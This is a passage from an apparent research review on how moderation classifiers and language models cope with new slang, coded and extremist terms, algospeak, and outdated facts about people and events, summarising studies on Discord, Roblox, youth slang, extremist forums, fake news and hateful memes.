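But hostile phrasing can make any odd word look harmful. Suppose that 10,000 posts use the word "kettles", and 100 of them use it to mean refugees while the rest mean the appliance. If 50 of the posts about refugees and 99 of the posts about appliances contain a complaint like the one above, a classifier that flagged every such complaint would be wrong about two times out of three. The risk is probably greater with a completely unfamiliar word. "I'm sick of glimmets" might refer to an ethnic group, a vegetable or a fault in a video game, and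 a model that doesn't know the harmless sense can't easily estimate how often people complain about it.

### One hundred hard messages from Discord

In July 2026, Okatsu and colleagues tested how much context helps people and models interpret real messages about cybercrime. They used messages from Discord, a chat platform divided into communities called servers. Some of the team had earlier helped collect about 1.28 million messages from 55 servers, which they found with search terms such as "scam" and "drug". One author then picked 100 messages that looked hard to interpret because of slang, coded terms, abbreviations or insider references. In 73 of them, a term had a relevant meaning that Wiktionary, a collaborative online dictionary, did not list.

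Three graduate students at a Japanese university interpreted each message in three stages. They first saw only the message, then the 20 messages before it and the 20 after it. In the last stage, they could read the whole channel and use web searches, dictionaries and locally run language models. They could not change earlier answers. Afterwards they agreed on a reference interpretation for each message, and a security expert reviewed it.

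OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, two open models released in 2025, interpreted the same messages with and without the 40 surrounding messages. The prompt asked for a short explanation and did not mention crime. Okatsu and colleagues avoided telling the model to act as a security analyst because this might have biased it toward criminal interpretations of ambiguous messages, but they didn't test this. Three other graduate students then compared every interpretation with the reference and labeled it by majority vote.

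| Reader | Information | Match | Partial match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | Message only | 2.7 | 4.0 | 93.3 |
| Human average | 40 surrounding messages | 5.3 | 13.3 | 81.3 |
| Human average | Full history and outside sources | 62.7 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Message only | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40 surrounding messages | 58 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Message only | 33 | 37 | 30 |
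| GPT-OSS-20B | 40 surrounding messages | 41 | 32 | 27 |

A single chat message offers few clues to a term's meaning, yet with only the message, both models matched the reference on at least 33 of the 100, against fewer than three for the average student. This lead suggests that the models relied on memory, as many of the terms were probably in their training data. The messages date from October 2023. The paper doesn't give the models' training cutoff, but OpenAI released both in 2025, so their training data may well cover the same period and slang. The experiment therefore tests obscure language more than language that is new to the model.

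Adding the surrounding messages produced 21 more matches for the larger model and 8 more for the smaller one, although the two had been close on the messages alone. The larger model apparently made better use of the context. However, each model answered only once per message in each condition, with some randomness in its wording, so part of the difference may be chance.

The students gained fewer than three matches from the same context. They could often tell that a conversation was about cybercrime or an illegal sale without knowing what a particular term meant. Outside sources helped much more, but some terms remained unclear even then. For example, nobody could establish what "rw" stood for in "Lemme google rw".

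The comparison also puts the students at a disadvantage. They did the task in Japanese, although the messages contained English slang, and they could answer "unknown" when they couldn't infer a meaning, an option the models' prompt didn't offer. The low human scores are therefore weak evidence of how a native English speaker who knew these communities would have done.

The models' most worrying errors came from coded terms with a plausible literal meaning. The message "isn't that the cheese pizza video?" referred to child sexual abuse material, but a model interpreted it as a question about a video of pizza. The sentence sounds natural under both readings, so it offers little evidence against the literal one. Abbreviations and references known only within one community, such as "djs", also caused errors. Distorted spelling was less of a problem. With enough context, the models sometimes understood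 "pulling m3th0d", where digits replace two letters in "method". The paper gives examples of these errors but no counts for each type.

The students had different difficulties. Informal spelling and missing words confused them, as in "how do u loot ppl need to be a group memb". Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 78.5 in the last stage for interpretations that matched the reference and 75.8 for those that didn't. A moderation team that sends difficult posts to human reviewers can't assume the reviewers will notice their own mistakes.

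The same three students wrote the reference answers and the human interpretations that the study scored, which probably raises the human score of 62.7 in the last stage. They could also consult language models before agreeing on the references, which may have brought some references closer to a model's interpretation. The three evaluators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three chose the same label for about 62% of the interpretations.

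Interpretation is also a different task from classification. A classifier might correctly flag a message about an illegal sale without knowing what is for sale, so misreading a message doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. But sometimes the lost detail is the harmful part. One model interpreted a message as an invitation to wake up and enjoy the weekend, when according to the reference interpretation it encouraged friends to smoke cannabis. The experiment can't show how often either case occurs, because the models weren't asked for verdicts. One author chose the messages for their difficulty, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary chat. Without a comparison set of harmless messages, the experiment also can't show how often the models mistook innocent slang for references to crime.

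### Tests with ordinary new words

Studies of ordinary neologisms better separate what a model remembers from what it infers. The older studies used models that are now well out of date, but their methods are still useful.

NEO-BENCH (Zheng and colleagues, early 2024) has a gap-filling task whose six options include both the new term and an ordinary word that also fits. The models tested chose the ordinary word 28% of the time on average. They had inferred roughly what the gap required but had not connected that meaning with the new term. A classifier needs that connection because the post contains the new term.

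Old words with new meanings scored high on the gap-filling task but had the lowest share of correct definitions. Without context, the models tended to give a word's most common meaning. The new meaning had a low prior, as in the kettle example, and the passages helped to correct for this.

NEO-BENCH also shows that a model can pass knowledge tests on a term and still fail to use it properly. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three such tests on each of 100 terms, then had it translate a sentence containing each term. GPT-4 passed all three tests for 64 of the terms, but only 53% of its translations for those terms were good. Some of the errors came from the difficulty of translation itself. Even so, a moderation model that can define a slang term won't necessarily apply the definition when it classifies a post.

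In *SLANG*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether models follow the context. They took 408 recent phrases from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, and paired each with a usage example. For a second version, they invented new meanings for the same phrases and had GPT-4 write examples to match. A reader who relied only on the examples should have done about equally well on both versions, if the examples were equally clear. But when GPT-4 was asked directly, its accuracy fell from 47.2% on the real meanings to 21.0% on the invented ones, so it had apparently relied a good deal on the phrase itself.

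Their own method reduced this reliance. The model interpreted the phrase in its context, then interpreted the context with the phrase hidden, and then did so again with other details changed. It then combined the three answers. GPT-4's accuracy was 88.2% on the real meanings and 84.9% on the invented ones. Hiding an unfamiliar term might help a classifier notice what the rest of the post implies, although it would also remove any clues in the word itself. Mei and colleagues used an automatic measure of sentence similarity to mark the answers, so the scores should be treated with caution. They also removed hate speech from the test, so the results don't show whether the method works on insults.

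KoAGE, published in October 2026, includes much newer models and separates words by whether they appeared before or after each model's cutoff. The table gives the average scores of 13 commercial models. The three tasks use overlapping but different sets of words.

| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word without context | 34.7% | 11.1% |
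| Define it with one example sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the right word for a gap from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% |

One sentence of context nearly triples the share of correct definitions for the newest words, but more than two-thirds of the definitions are still wrong or incomplete. Gap-filling scores are much higher because the model only has to eliminate three alternatives. They are a poor guide to performance in moderation, where the model has no list of possible meanings to choose from.

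Kim and colleagues also compared three recent models on the same words with and without an example sentence, using only words from after each model's cutoff. With the sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of correct definitions rose from 23% to 42%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 11% to 42%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rose only from 15% to 17%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite recognised similar numbers of words without the sentence, but the sentence helped Claude Sonnet 5 far more. The two GPT-OSS models showed a similar pattern on Discord. Both comparisons suggest that developers can't use the number of terms a model already knows to judge how well it infers the meaning of unknown ones.

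These figures are approximate, since each model had only about 50 suitable words. Another language model graded the definitions and agreed with a human rater on only 72% of a sample written with an example sentence. Kim and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning settings or without extended reasoning, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

Having seen a word in training seems to help a model infer its meaning from context, even when the model can't define it without context. Kim and colleagues analyzed the words that the commercial models had failed to define without context. With one example sentence, the models correctly defined 39.8% of those from before their training cutoff and 25.8% of those from after it. The models may have retained enough about the older words from training to define them with the help of a sentence, but the newer words may also have been harder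 for other reasons.

KoAGE covers only newly formed words, whereas CNEO-BENCH, published in August 2026, includes 850 existing Chinese words with new meanings. One is the phrase for "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. Zhao and colleagues first asked 18 models to define each term without context. They then showed the models four sentences containing the term and asked which used the new sense. GPT-5.1 defined 55% of the terms correctly and picked the right sentence for 96%. Gemma3-4B, a much smaller model, defined only 19% but picked the right sentence for 91%.

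Models can therefore often detect an unusual use of a familiar word, even when they can't infer the new meaning. A classifier could use this ability to flag a post for closer inspection instead of approving it based on its literal meaning. But the test makes the unusual sentence easier to spot by putting it beside three ordinary ones, and a classifier normally processes one post at a time. Zhao and colleagues also removed harmful terms from their collection and did not require the test sentences to hide the new meaning.

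## Evidence from youth slang, euphemisms and insider language

Tests built on ordinary new words tend to leave out harmful ones. Other researchers have studied the slang of particular communities and kept the insults and threats. Their material includes children's chat, euphemisms that people use to get past filters, and the private vocabulary of extremist forums.

### Generation Alpha expressions

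Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language*, collected 100 expressions that people born since 2010 use on gaming, social media and video platforms. Mehta belongs to that generation and lists a middle school as her affiliation. The study compared four language models with 24 volunteers aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators.

The researchers gave each model one expression at a time and asked what it means, how its meaning might vary between platforms, and what safety concerns it might raise. They marked the answers against interpretations that young people had confirmed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers, with the groups that recognised harm best at the top.

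| Group | Recognition of harm | Basic meaning | Use in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers aged 11 to 14 | 92 | 98 | 96 |
| Claude | 42 | 68 | 56 |
| GPT-4 | 38 | 64 | 52 |
| Moderators | 38 | 72 | 45 |
| Gemini | 36 | 62 | 49 |
| Parents | 35 | 68 | 42 |
| Llama 3 | 33 | 58 | 42 |

The models did about as well as the adults. If GPT-4's scores are shares of the same 100 expressions, it defined 64 correctly but recognised the harm in only 38, so it must have missed the harm in about 26 that it defined correctly. The same subtraction gives at least 34 for the moderators.

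A correct definition describes how a phrase is usually used, and a hurtful use may differ. "Let him cook" means roughly that someone is doing well and should carry on. Mehta and Giunchiglia give one chat in which players say it about a skilled builder who is about to win a tournament, and another in which they say it sarcastically about a rival they expect to lose. A classifier that relies only on the definition will read the mockery as encouragement and allow it.

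The models misclassify "Is it acoustic" for a different reason. The phrase mocks someone by playing on the word "autistic", but the models classify it as neutral because they lack knowledge of this usage, and the polite-looking question gives little hint of it.

The models identified 66% to 76% of direct risks, such as overt bullying, but only 38% to 49% of disguised ones. They identified 32% to 42% of expressions that had become harmful over time.

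However, the column for use in context tests memory rather than contextual inference, because the models had to recall how usage differs between platforms without a conversation as input. A model given the chat about the losing rival might detect the sarcasm, but this experiment didn't test that.

Some of the paper's scores are also inconsistent. GPT-4 scored 52.3 for context overall, but 67.3 for gaming, 65.8 for social media and 59.4 for mixed settings. An average can't be lower than every score it averages, so the overall score and the breakdown must measure different things. The other three models show the same discrepancy. The comparison with people is uneven, because the young volunteers worked from screenshots of the platforms while the parents filled in an online questionnaire. The scores are best read as a rough ranking.

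Mehta and Giunchiglia call "skibidi" and "gyatt" emerging expressions, but they don't date the 100 terms or name the model versions. The study therefore can't show whether any of the terms came into use after a model's training cutoff.

Whether a remark hurts can also depend on who makes it. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese data set of language that young people find toxic. Their judgements varied with the source of a remark as well as with features of its text, and giving detection methods this extra information significantly improved their accuracy overall. Many classifiers receive only the text. However, the study concerns perception and doesn't test terms newer than a model's cutoff.

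### Euphemisms that people use to avoid filters

Some people reword posts that they expect an automatic filter to remove. A well-known example is "unalive", which stands for "kill" or "suicide". Researchers call this language algospeak. Some people use it to hide abuse, but others have legitimate reasons, such as discussing sex education on a platform that restricts sexual words.

Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, asked GPT-4 to decode 69 algospeak terms. An earlier team had collected the terms in June 2022 and confirmed their use in interviews with 19 TikTok creators. Fillies and Paschke dropped one emoji because GPT-4 would not display an answer. GPT-4 resolved 54 of the remaining 68 terms (79.4%). When they added an example sentence for each of the 14 misses, it resolved 13 of them, bringing the total to 98.5%.

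The second figure only approximates GPT-4's accuracy with context, because the team didn't retest the 54 terms that GPT-4 had already resolved. Counting those terms as correct assumes that adding a sentence of context never turns a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-4 also had a second attempt at the difficult terms, which may account for some of the gain.

The prompts also helped GPT-4 considerably. They told it what kind of change to expect, for instance that a phrase sounded like another phrase, and the team had refined them on these same terms until GPT-4 got more than half of each type right. A classifier on a platform gets no such hint and must first detect that an ordinary-looking word stands for something else. The experiment didn't test this, because it included no words used in their ordinary sense.

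Without a surrounding sentence, GPT-4 correctly interpreted all 17 unfamiliar spellings, in which the original word is still partly visible, but only about 60% of the emoji. With a sentence, it also interpreted the rest of the emoji correctly. Context helps more with emoji because an emoji often has no fixed link to what it stands for.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they apply only to established terms. The press had written about algospeak in 2022, and Fillies and Paschke suggest that this coverage may explain GPT-4's knowledge of the terms. The terms therefore probably predate its training cutoff, and the 79.4% may largely reflect memorised knowledge. Fillies and Paschke expect the model to be less reliable on newer terms.

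Decoding a term also does not settle how to moderate the post. Many of the 68 terms refer to subjects that are not harmful in themselves, such as autism, abortion or being a lesbian. If a system decodes the euphemism and passes the plain word to a classifier that associates minority groups with toxicity, it may flag a harmless post that it would otherwise have let through.

*Youth language and emerging slurs* (Fillies and Paschke, 2025) compares four hate speech classifiers, three from research and one commercial, on three test sets. The first contains emerging hate terms from young people's language, the second contains established hate terms, and the third tests for overfitting, which means that a model has learned its training examples too closely to handle others.

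Comparing results on the first two sets helps explain why a classifier fails. If it does badly on both, it is poor at detecting hate speech in general. If it does well on established terms but badly on emerging ones, unfamiliar vocabulary is the more likely explanation. Fillies and Paschke introduce a Youth Language Bias Score, where "bias" means the systematic error that emerging youth slurs cause. They found that young people's language affects the classifiers' performance.

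The third set matters once developers try to fix the problem. Fillies and Paschke fine-tuned a classifier on youth language, and a classifier can memorize a few new slurs without getting better at recognizing the next ones. However, a term emerging among young people isn't necessarily newer than a classifier's training data, since it may only have been rare there.

### Political coded terms

Political speakers sometimes use a dogwhistle, an ordinary expression with a second meaning that only insiders are supposed to recognise. Detecting one is harder than decoding a strange spelling because most people who use the expression intend only its ordinary meaning, and a classifier has to tell the two uses apart.

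Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 300 dogwhistles and asked a language model for their hidden meanings. According to *IYKYK* (de Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2026), the model did better when the prompt included cues such as a definition of "dogwhistle". That prompt tells the model to look for a hidden meaning, so it would also make the model more likely to see one in words that someone used innocently.

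The harder task was to find the dogwhistle in a real example of its use. Mendelsohn and colleagues checked this by hand on only five samples and said it needed a larger, more rigorous analysis. A glossary also contains only terms that outsiders have already identified. A model may have read explanations of them in training, so success on the glossary is weak evidence that it can recognize dogwhistles that emerge after its cutoff.

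### The vocabulary of two extremist forums

*IYKYK* studies, at a much larger scale, the misogynistic forum Incels and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. De Kock and colleagues gathered 19.4 million posts and used statistical methods to pick 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Sociology researchers who specialise in these groups then decided which words were in-group language by asking themselves whether seeing someone use the word in a neutral setting would make them think the person belonged to the community.

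This standard concerns membership rather than harm. Forum members also use their own words for ordinary subjects, as in one example post that gives advice about going to the gym. A classifier that treated every insider word as hateful would flag that post.

Seven models had to identify the in-group words. The best, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. The gap is misleading because 1,401 of the Incels candidates were in-group words, compared with 399 of the Stormfront ones. A system that labelled every candidate an in-group word would get an F1 of about 63% for Incels and 23% for Stormfront. Llama 3.3 beat that baseline by a wider margin on Stormfront.

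The Incels words were also easier to spot from their form, because members keep reusing the same few fragments in new words. The list has 1,401 words, and 570 of them contain one of seven common fragments. When the team removed those 570 words, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

When given posts that contained the word, most models caught more in-group words but also raised more false alarms, and F1 did not consistently improve. De Kock and colleagues suspect that the prompt was partly responsible because it named the forum the posts came from. This kind of context can make a model more likely to flag a word without helping it interpret the word correctly.

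Context helped much more when the task was to define the words. Specialists judged 300 of Llama 3.3's definitions for each forum at each level of context. The share of Incels definitions that were correct rose from 44.7% when the model was given only the word and an explanation of in-group language to 90.3% when it was given full instructions and ten posts containing the word. Part of that rise came from the full instructions, which named the forum and its ideology, but adding the posts still improved the results substantially.

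For Incels, the first post brought only a small improvement. Most classifiers judge one post at a time, so their situation is closer to the one-post condition than to the ten-post condition. For Stormfront, a single post helped a great deal, but the score with ten posts was not much better, at 73.5%.

In one Incels post, a member describes a film using the forum's slang for suicide and for a mass murder of women. Llama 3.3 defined the first term as forming romantic relationships and the second as extreme distress or rage. Its translation reads smoothly, and a moderator who relied on it would have no reason to suspect that the post mentions a massacre.

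The posts used to find the vocabulary date from 2018 to 2024, and the models came out towards the end of that period. Most of the terms probably predate the models' cutoffs, but de Kock and colleagues did not test the effect of time. A model can fail to learn a term that predates its cutoff, because developers commonly remove toxic text from training data. De Kock and colleagues argue that this filtering leaves models poorly prepared to recognise extremist language. If they are right, a later cutoff won't necessarily help models recognise these terms.

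### Roblox chat

Roblox is an online gaming platform with many underage players. Its automatic filter checks chat messages and masks parts of them before other players see them. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded about two million messages on public servers of four popular games in 2024 and 2025. The filter had masked text in about 4% of them.

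The classifier often caught explicit words that stood alone, but it missed harm that built up over a conversation. The clearest case is grooming, in which someone wins a child's trust to exploit them. Asking a child's age or which other apps they use is normal small talk. The danger shows only when such questions follow one another, and a glossary of slang would not reveal it.

Language models that could read more of the conversation also made many errors. The team divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages and tested four models on 2,000 blocks that people had labelled. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, caught 71% of the unsafe blocks, but only 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. A block from a public server can contain several conversations at once, which may have made the task harder.

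The team then ran this model on the whole collection, reviewed 440 of the conversations it had confidently labelled unsafe, and agreed with it on 322. The review shows that a good deal of harmful chat gets past the filter. The share that gets past is still unknown, because the reviewers didn't check a sample of the conversations the model had not labelled unsafe.

Kaushik and colleagues also followed 94 players whose messages the filter had masked before, and these players kept changing their wording in response. Moderation is therefore one cause of temporal drift, and a classifier that learns today's coded terms gives some users a reason to replace them. Some of the slang in these chats may be newer than the training data of GPT-OSS-120B, which was released in 2025. Much of the wording in the grooming conversations, however, is ordinary English.

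### Which slang context resolves

Context helps most when people use a term in ways that reveal its meaning and the model has several of those uses to draw on, as with the Incels vocabulary. It should also help with sarcasm if the classifier has access to the preceding messages. For example, the mocking use of "let him cook" comes with laughter and a prediction that the player will lose. Sometimes the best evidence comes only after the classifier has judged the message. In another of Mehta and Giunchiglia's examples, a user posts a selfie, gets a sarcastic compliment and then deletes the picture.

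The meanings of acronyms and symbols are much harder to infer. A Stormfront member looking for a Ku Klux Klan group signed off with "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Llama 3.3 invented a different phrase that fit the letters. The post mentioned the Klan openly, so a classifier could have flagged it without understanding the acronym. In other posts, the acronym might be the only clue to the writer's politics.

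Context can also point firmly to the wrong sense of a word. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme on these forums, but all ten posts that de Kock and colleagues supplied were about helicopters. More posts might have included the meme. In the Discord study, coded terms that also made sense when read literally caused similar errors.

None of these studies separates terms from before a model's cutoff from terms that appeared after it. They mostly test language that is obscure to outsiders, much of which was probably in use when developers collected the training data. The models tested are also no longer current, and newer ones may do better on the same terms. Models can rely less on memory for slang that appeared after their cutoff, so scores like GPT-4's 79.4% on established euphemisms likely overstate how well they would handle new slang.

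## Outdated facts about people, groups and events

People give a new word its meaning by using it, so each use is evidence of what the word means. But a post may contain no evidence that a fact has changed, as in the earlier example, where an appeal court quashed the councillor's conviction.

### Three posts whose correct label changes

In the invented cases below, a platform bans praise for outlawed terrorist groups, false claims about who is standing for election, and mockery of people who have recently died. The posts are:

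- "So proud of the Northern Guard lads today."
- "Marta Lind has dropped out of the mayor's race, so pick someone else."
- "Dan Orrell moves so slowly on stage that someone should check his pulse."

| What changes | Correct label before | Correct label after | Error of a classifier that has the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government outlaws the Northern Guard | Harmless | Harmful | Misses the post |
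| Lind withdraws | Harmful | Harmless | Wrongly flags the post |
| Orrell dies | Harmless | Harmful | Misses the post |

The earlier formula for updating odds shows why the wording doesn't help. Suppose a classifier estimates odds of 1 to 49 that the government has outlawed the Northern Guard since the training cutoff. A supporter is about equally likely to write the first post whether or not there is a ban, so the odds stay at 1 to 49, a probability of 2%. The second post is no more informative, because someone who invents a withdrawal will try to write what an honest person would write about a real one.

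Sometimes the local context mentions the fact. A supporter may write "they can ban our name but they can't ban us", and people may reply to the joke about Orrell with "rest in peace". But these are only claims, and people post the same replies when a death is a hoax.

The date of the post matters too. If Orrell dies on a Tuesday, the joke that was harmless on Monday is cruel on Wednesday. A classifier that receives only the text can't determine whether the joke was posted before or after his death, even if it has information about the death.

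A classifier can still use context to work out which fact to check. Context can suggest that the Northern Guard is a political group rather than a football team, and that the verdict depends on the group's legal status. The classifier could then send the post to a human moderator or a search system instead of relying on what it learned in training.

### When memory and the text disagree

Suppose the thread about Lind includes a news article that reports her withdrawal, but the model learned in training that she is a candidate. The model may rely on the article and treat the post as true. It may rely on its training and classify the post as if the article weren't there. Or it may treat the article as false and flag it along with the post.

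The first response is the only right one if the article is genuine, but it lets a false claim through if the article is fabricated. A classifier therefore can't solve the problem by always relying on the text or always relying on its memory.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) measured how often models answer from a passage they are given and how often from what they learned in training. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number, and asked the questions again. In one example, the altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

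Their memorisation ratio compares the two kinds of answer:

memorisation ratio = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute from the passage. The table shows the ratio for T5, a Google language model that the team fine-tuned to answer questions. The last column shows the ratio after the team added altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer.

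| Test questions | Standard training | With altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the training set | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| New questions whose answers appear in the training set | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New questions whose answers don't appear there | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Questions about news articles, from another data set | 9.3% | 0.6% |

The model mostly fell back on answers from its fine-tuning data. This matters for fine-tuned classifiers, which may have been trained on hundreds of labelled posts that name the same politician. Larger versions of T5 relied on memory more. Between 60 million and 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on the kinds of question in the first two rows.

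As well as size, training appears to affect how much a model relies on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model that read several passages at once, both in training and in testing. The model relied on memory in less than 3.6% of cases on one data set and 8.5% on another. Reliance on memory increased when the retrieved passages were less likely to contain the answer. A model apparently learns to rely on supplied text if that text was usually helpful in training.

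The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these, and the model had made up almost half of them. For example, after they altered a passage to say that "El Pollo Loco", which means "the crazy chicken", means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Some of the altered passages were also clumsy. Human graders found the expected answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

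The models were often less confident when the passage contradicted their memory. On questions similar to the training data, they were less confident with the altered passage than with the original about 74% of the time. Low confidence could therefore be a reason to check a post, although a platform has only one version of each post and so can't make the same comparison.

A low ratio is also ambiguous, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. The model may have relied on the passage, or it may never have learned the original answer. The paper calculates the ratio separately for each question about each person or thing and adds a score for how much context changes the model's answers. Separate figures would be more useful for moderation than one average, since a model may update its answers when given news about an obscure councillor but keep its old ones when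 given news about a president.

These experiments tested question answering, and their results may not carry over to classification. The tests treat the passage as a trusted source, but a post under moderation may itself be false. The test questions also ask for the disputed fact directly, whereas a classifier has to recognize that its verdict depends on one. The models tested are several years old, and current models are larger and trained differently, so the T5 percentages can't be used to predict their behavior.

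### Names as shortcuts to a verdict

More direct evidence comes from fake-news detection. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier's tendency to associate a name with a label, which they call entity bias. They compared Chinese news posts on Weibo from 2010 to 2017 with posts from 2018.

| Name in the post | Posts, 2010–2017 | Share fake | Posts, 2018 | Share fake |
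|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Beijing | 543 | 51% | 197 | 32% |

A detector that labelled every post about Trump as real would have been right 97% of the time in the earlier period and 33% of the time in 2018. Unlike the names of the cooking show contestants, which the classifiers had hardly seen before, Trump's name is familiar, but a detector that relied on its earlier association with real posts would mislabel most of those from 2018.

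Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of names from the effect of everything else. During training, one model saw only the names in a post and another saw the whole text. The system combined their scores:

probability that the post is fake = σ(α × text score + (1 − α) × name score)

The function σ converts the combined score into a probability, and α sets the weight of each part. The names-only model learns much of the association between names and labels, so the other model tends to learn less of it. The system leaves out the name score when it classifies new posts.

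The team tested this on five detectors, using posts from 2018 that were newer than all the training data. Macro F1 rose by 0.011 to 0.026 on the Weibo posts (from 0.760 to 0.771 for a BERT detector) and by 0.001 to 0.011 on English celebrity news. The method also randomly deleted or masked words and names during training, which may account for part of the gain.

The gains are small, perhaps because removing an old association doesn't supply a new fact. The share of fake posts about Trump depends on which rumours people spread and which posts the researchers collected, so it isn't a fact about Trump himself. The study is therefore evidence that classifiers can learn outdated associations, but it doesn't test whether they have correct information about who holds office or who has died.

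Ignoring names would also be the wrong remedy for some policies. Only the name makes the post about the Northern Guard harmful, so a classifier that ignored it would treat praise for a terrorist group like praise for a football team.

### Adding background about the people and groups in a post

Another approach is to give the classifier a short description of whoever the post mentions. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (October 2025), Brook and Markov had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write such descriptions for 21,480 tweets from accounts linked to hate groups. They gave Gemini only the names that another program had found in the tweet in one version, and the whole tweet in the other.

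The best method converted the tweet and the background into separate lists of numbers and gave both to a small neural network. The table shows macro F1 for this method and two comparisons.

| Background | Hateful or not | Type of implicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia summaries for the names | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Gemini, from the names alone | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Gemini, from the whole tweet | 0.75 | 0.53 |

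Background written from names alone raised the first score by 0.01 and lowered the second by 0.05. Background written from the whole tweet improved both, partly because a name alone can be ambiguous. One tweet claimed that "trump" had sought visas for foreign workers. Given only the names, Gemini explained that a trump is a playing card that outranks the others. Given the whole tweet, it recognized that the name meant Donald Trump and described, from memory, his use of visas for temporary workers.

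The background also caused errors. The classifier with full-tweet background missed 158 hateful tweets that the classifier without it had caught, and wrongly flagged 187 harmless tweets that the other classifier had passed. One of the harmless tweets warned people that becoming a "groyper", a member of an American far-right movement, would ruin their lives. Gemini's background described the movement's white supremacist views, and the classifier then flagged the warning as hateful. The prompt may have contributed, because it told Gemini that the background was for detecting hate speech.

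Brook and Markov didn't test outdated background information. Their tweets come from a data set published in 2021, and Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from 2024, so the model had probably learned about most of the people and events the tweets mention. Posts on a platform, by contrast, are newer than the model that classifies them. Brook and Markov caution that references in posts and memes change quickly and that their data covers only short periods.

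Outdated background could be worse than none. Suppose the description of the Northern Guard still calls it a legal political movement. The classifier then receives an undated false statement that looks authoritative. If training with accurate background has taught the classifier to rely on such descriptions, it is more likely to rely on this one. Training on altered passages, as Longpre and colleagues did, could have the same effect because it rewards the model for following whatever text it receives.

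Suppose that, without background, a classifier correctly judges 60% of the posts whose label depends on a fact about a person or group. If it always follows any background it has, the background helps only if it is current for more than 60% of those posts. The share of posts with current background matters more than the share of descriptions that are current, because one outdated description of someone in the news can affect more posts than hundreds of outdated descriptions of forgotten politicians.

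### Memes about public figures and events

Memes often leave the key fact unstated. Ron Zhu, who won a 2020 competition on detecting hateful memes, noted in *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* (2020) that new memes appear every few days or weeks and refer to news, celebrities and historical events. He doubted that a fixed source such as Wikipedia would be enough, and he thought knowledge inside a model was hard to update.

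His system used a Google service that matches pictures with people and things on the web, and gave the names it found to the classifier as tags. Combined with labels for the race and gender of the people shown, the tags clearly helped one of the models he tried. The name tags also helped a second model, but made little difference to two others or lowered their scores. A name can only help if the model already has information about the person or can learn it from the training memes.

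Brook and Markov also tested background information on a collection of misogynous and harmless memes. It raised macro F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, a larger gain than on tweets. But Gemini scored 0.86 when it classified the memes directly, so the background mainly gave a weaker classifier some of the information Gemini already had. In one error, Gemini failed to recognise Bill Cosby and described the picture as a scene from a different sitcom. The background therefore missed the allusion to drugging and sexual assault, and the classifier labelled the meme harmless.

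*Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presented ProKDA, which puts the background into the model's weights instead of its input, so the model looks nothing up when it classifies a new meme. For each training meme, GPT-4o wrote one or two search queries, read the Wikipedia results and explained the caption, the picture and how the two work together. Qwen2.5-VL, an open image-and-text model, first learned to produce these explanations, then learned to label memes as hateful or harmless, and finally trained again on the memes it was least confident about.

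The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test memes, half of them hateful, for the versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Training | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Background, then labels | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| Labels, then uncertain memes | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| Background, labels, then uncertain memes | 80.2% | 83.5% |

Learning the background raised accuracy by 3.1 to 6.3 percentage points. Facts about people and events may account for only part of this gain, because GPT-4o had the correct label and the targeted group when it wrote each explanation. Qwen2.5-VL therefore also learned why each meme was or wasn't hateful. None of the accuracy comparisons separates the effect of learning these reasons from the effect of the Wikipedia facts.

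The method suits references that don't change. One of the training memes refers to the Holocaust, which a model needs to learn about only once. The test memes come from data sets published between 2020 and 2024, so the results don't show how well ProKDA copes with later events. The model can't recognise an allusion to last week's news unless someone retrains it or supplies the missing fact.

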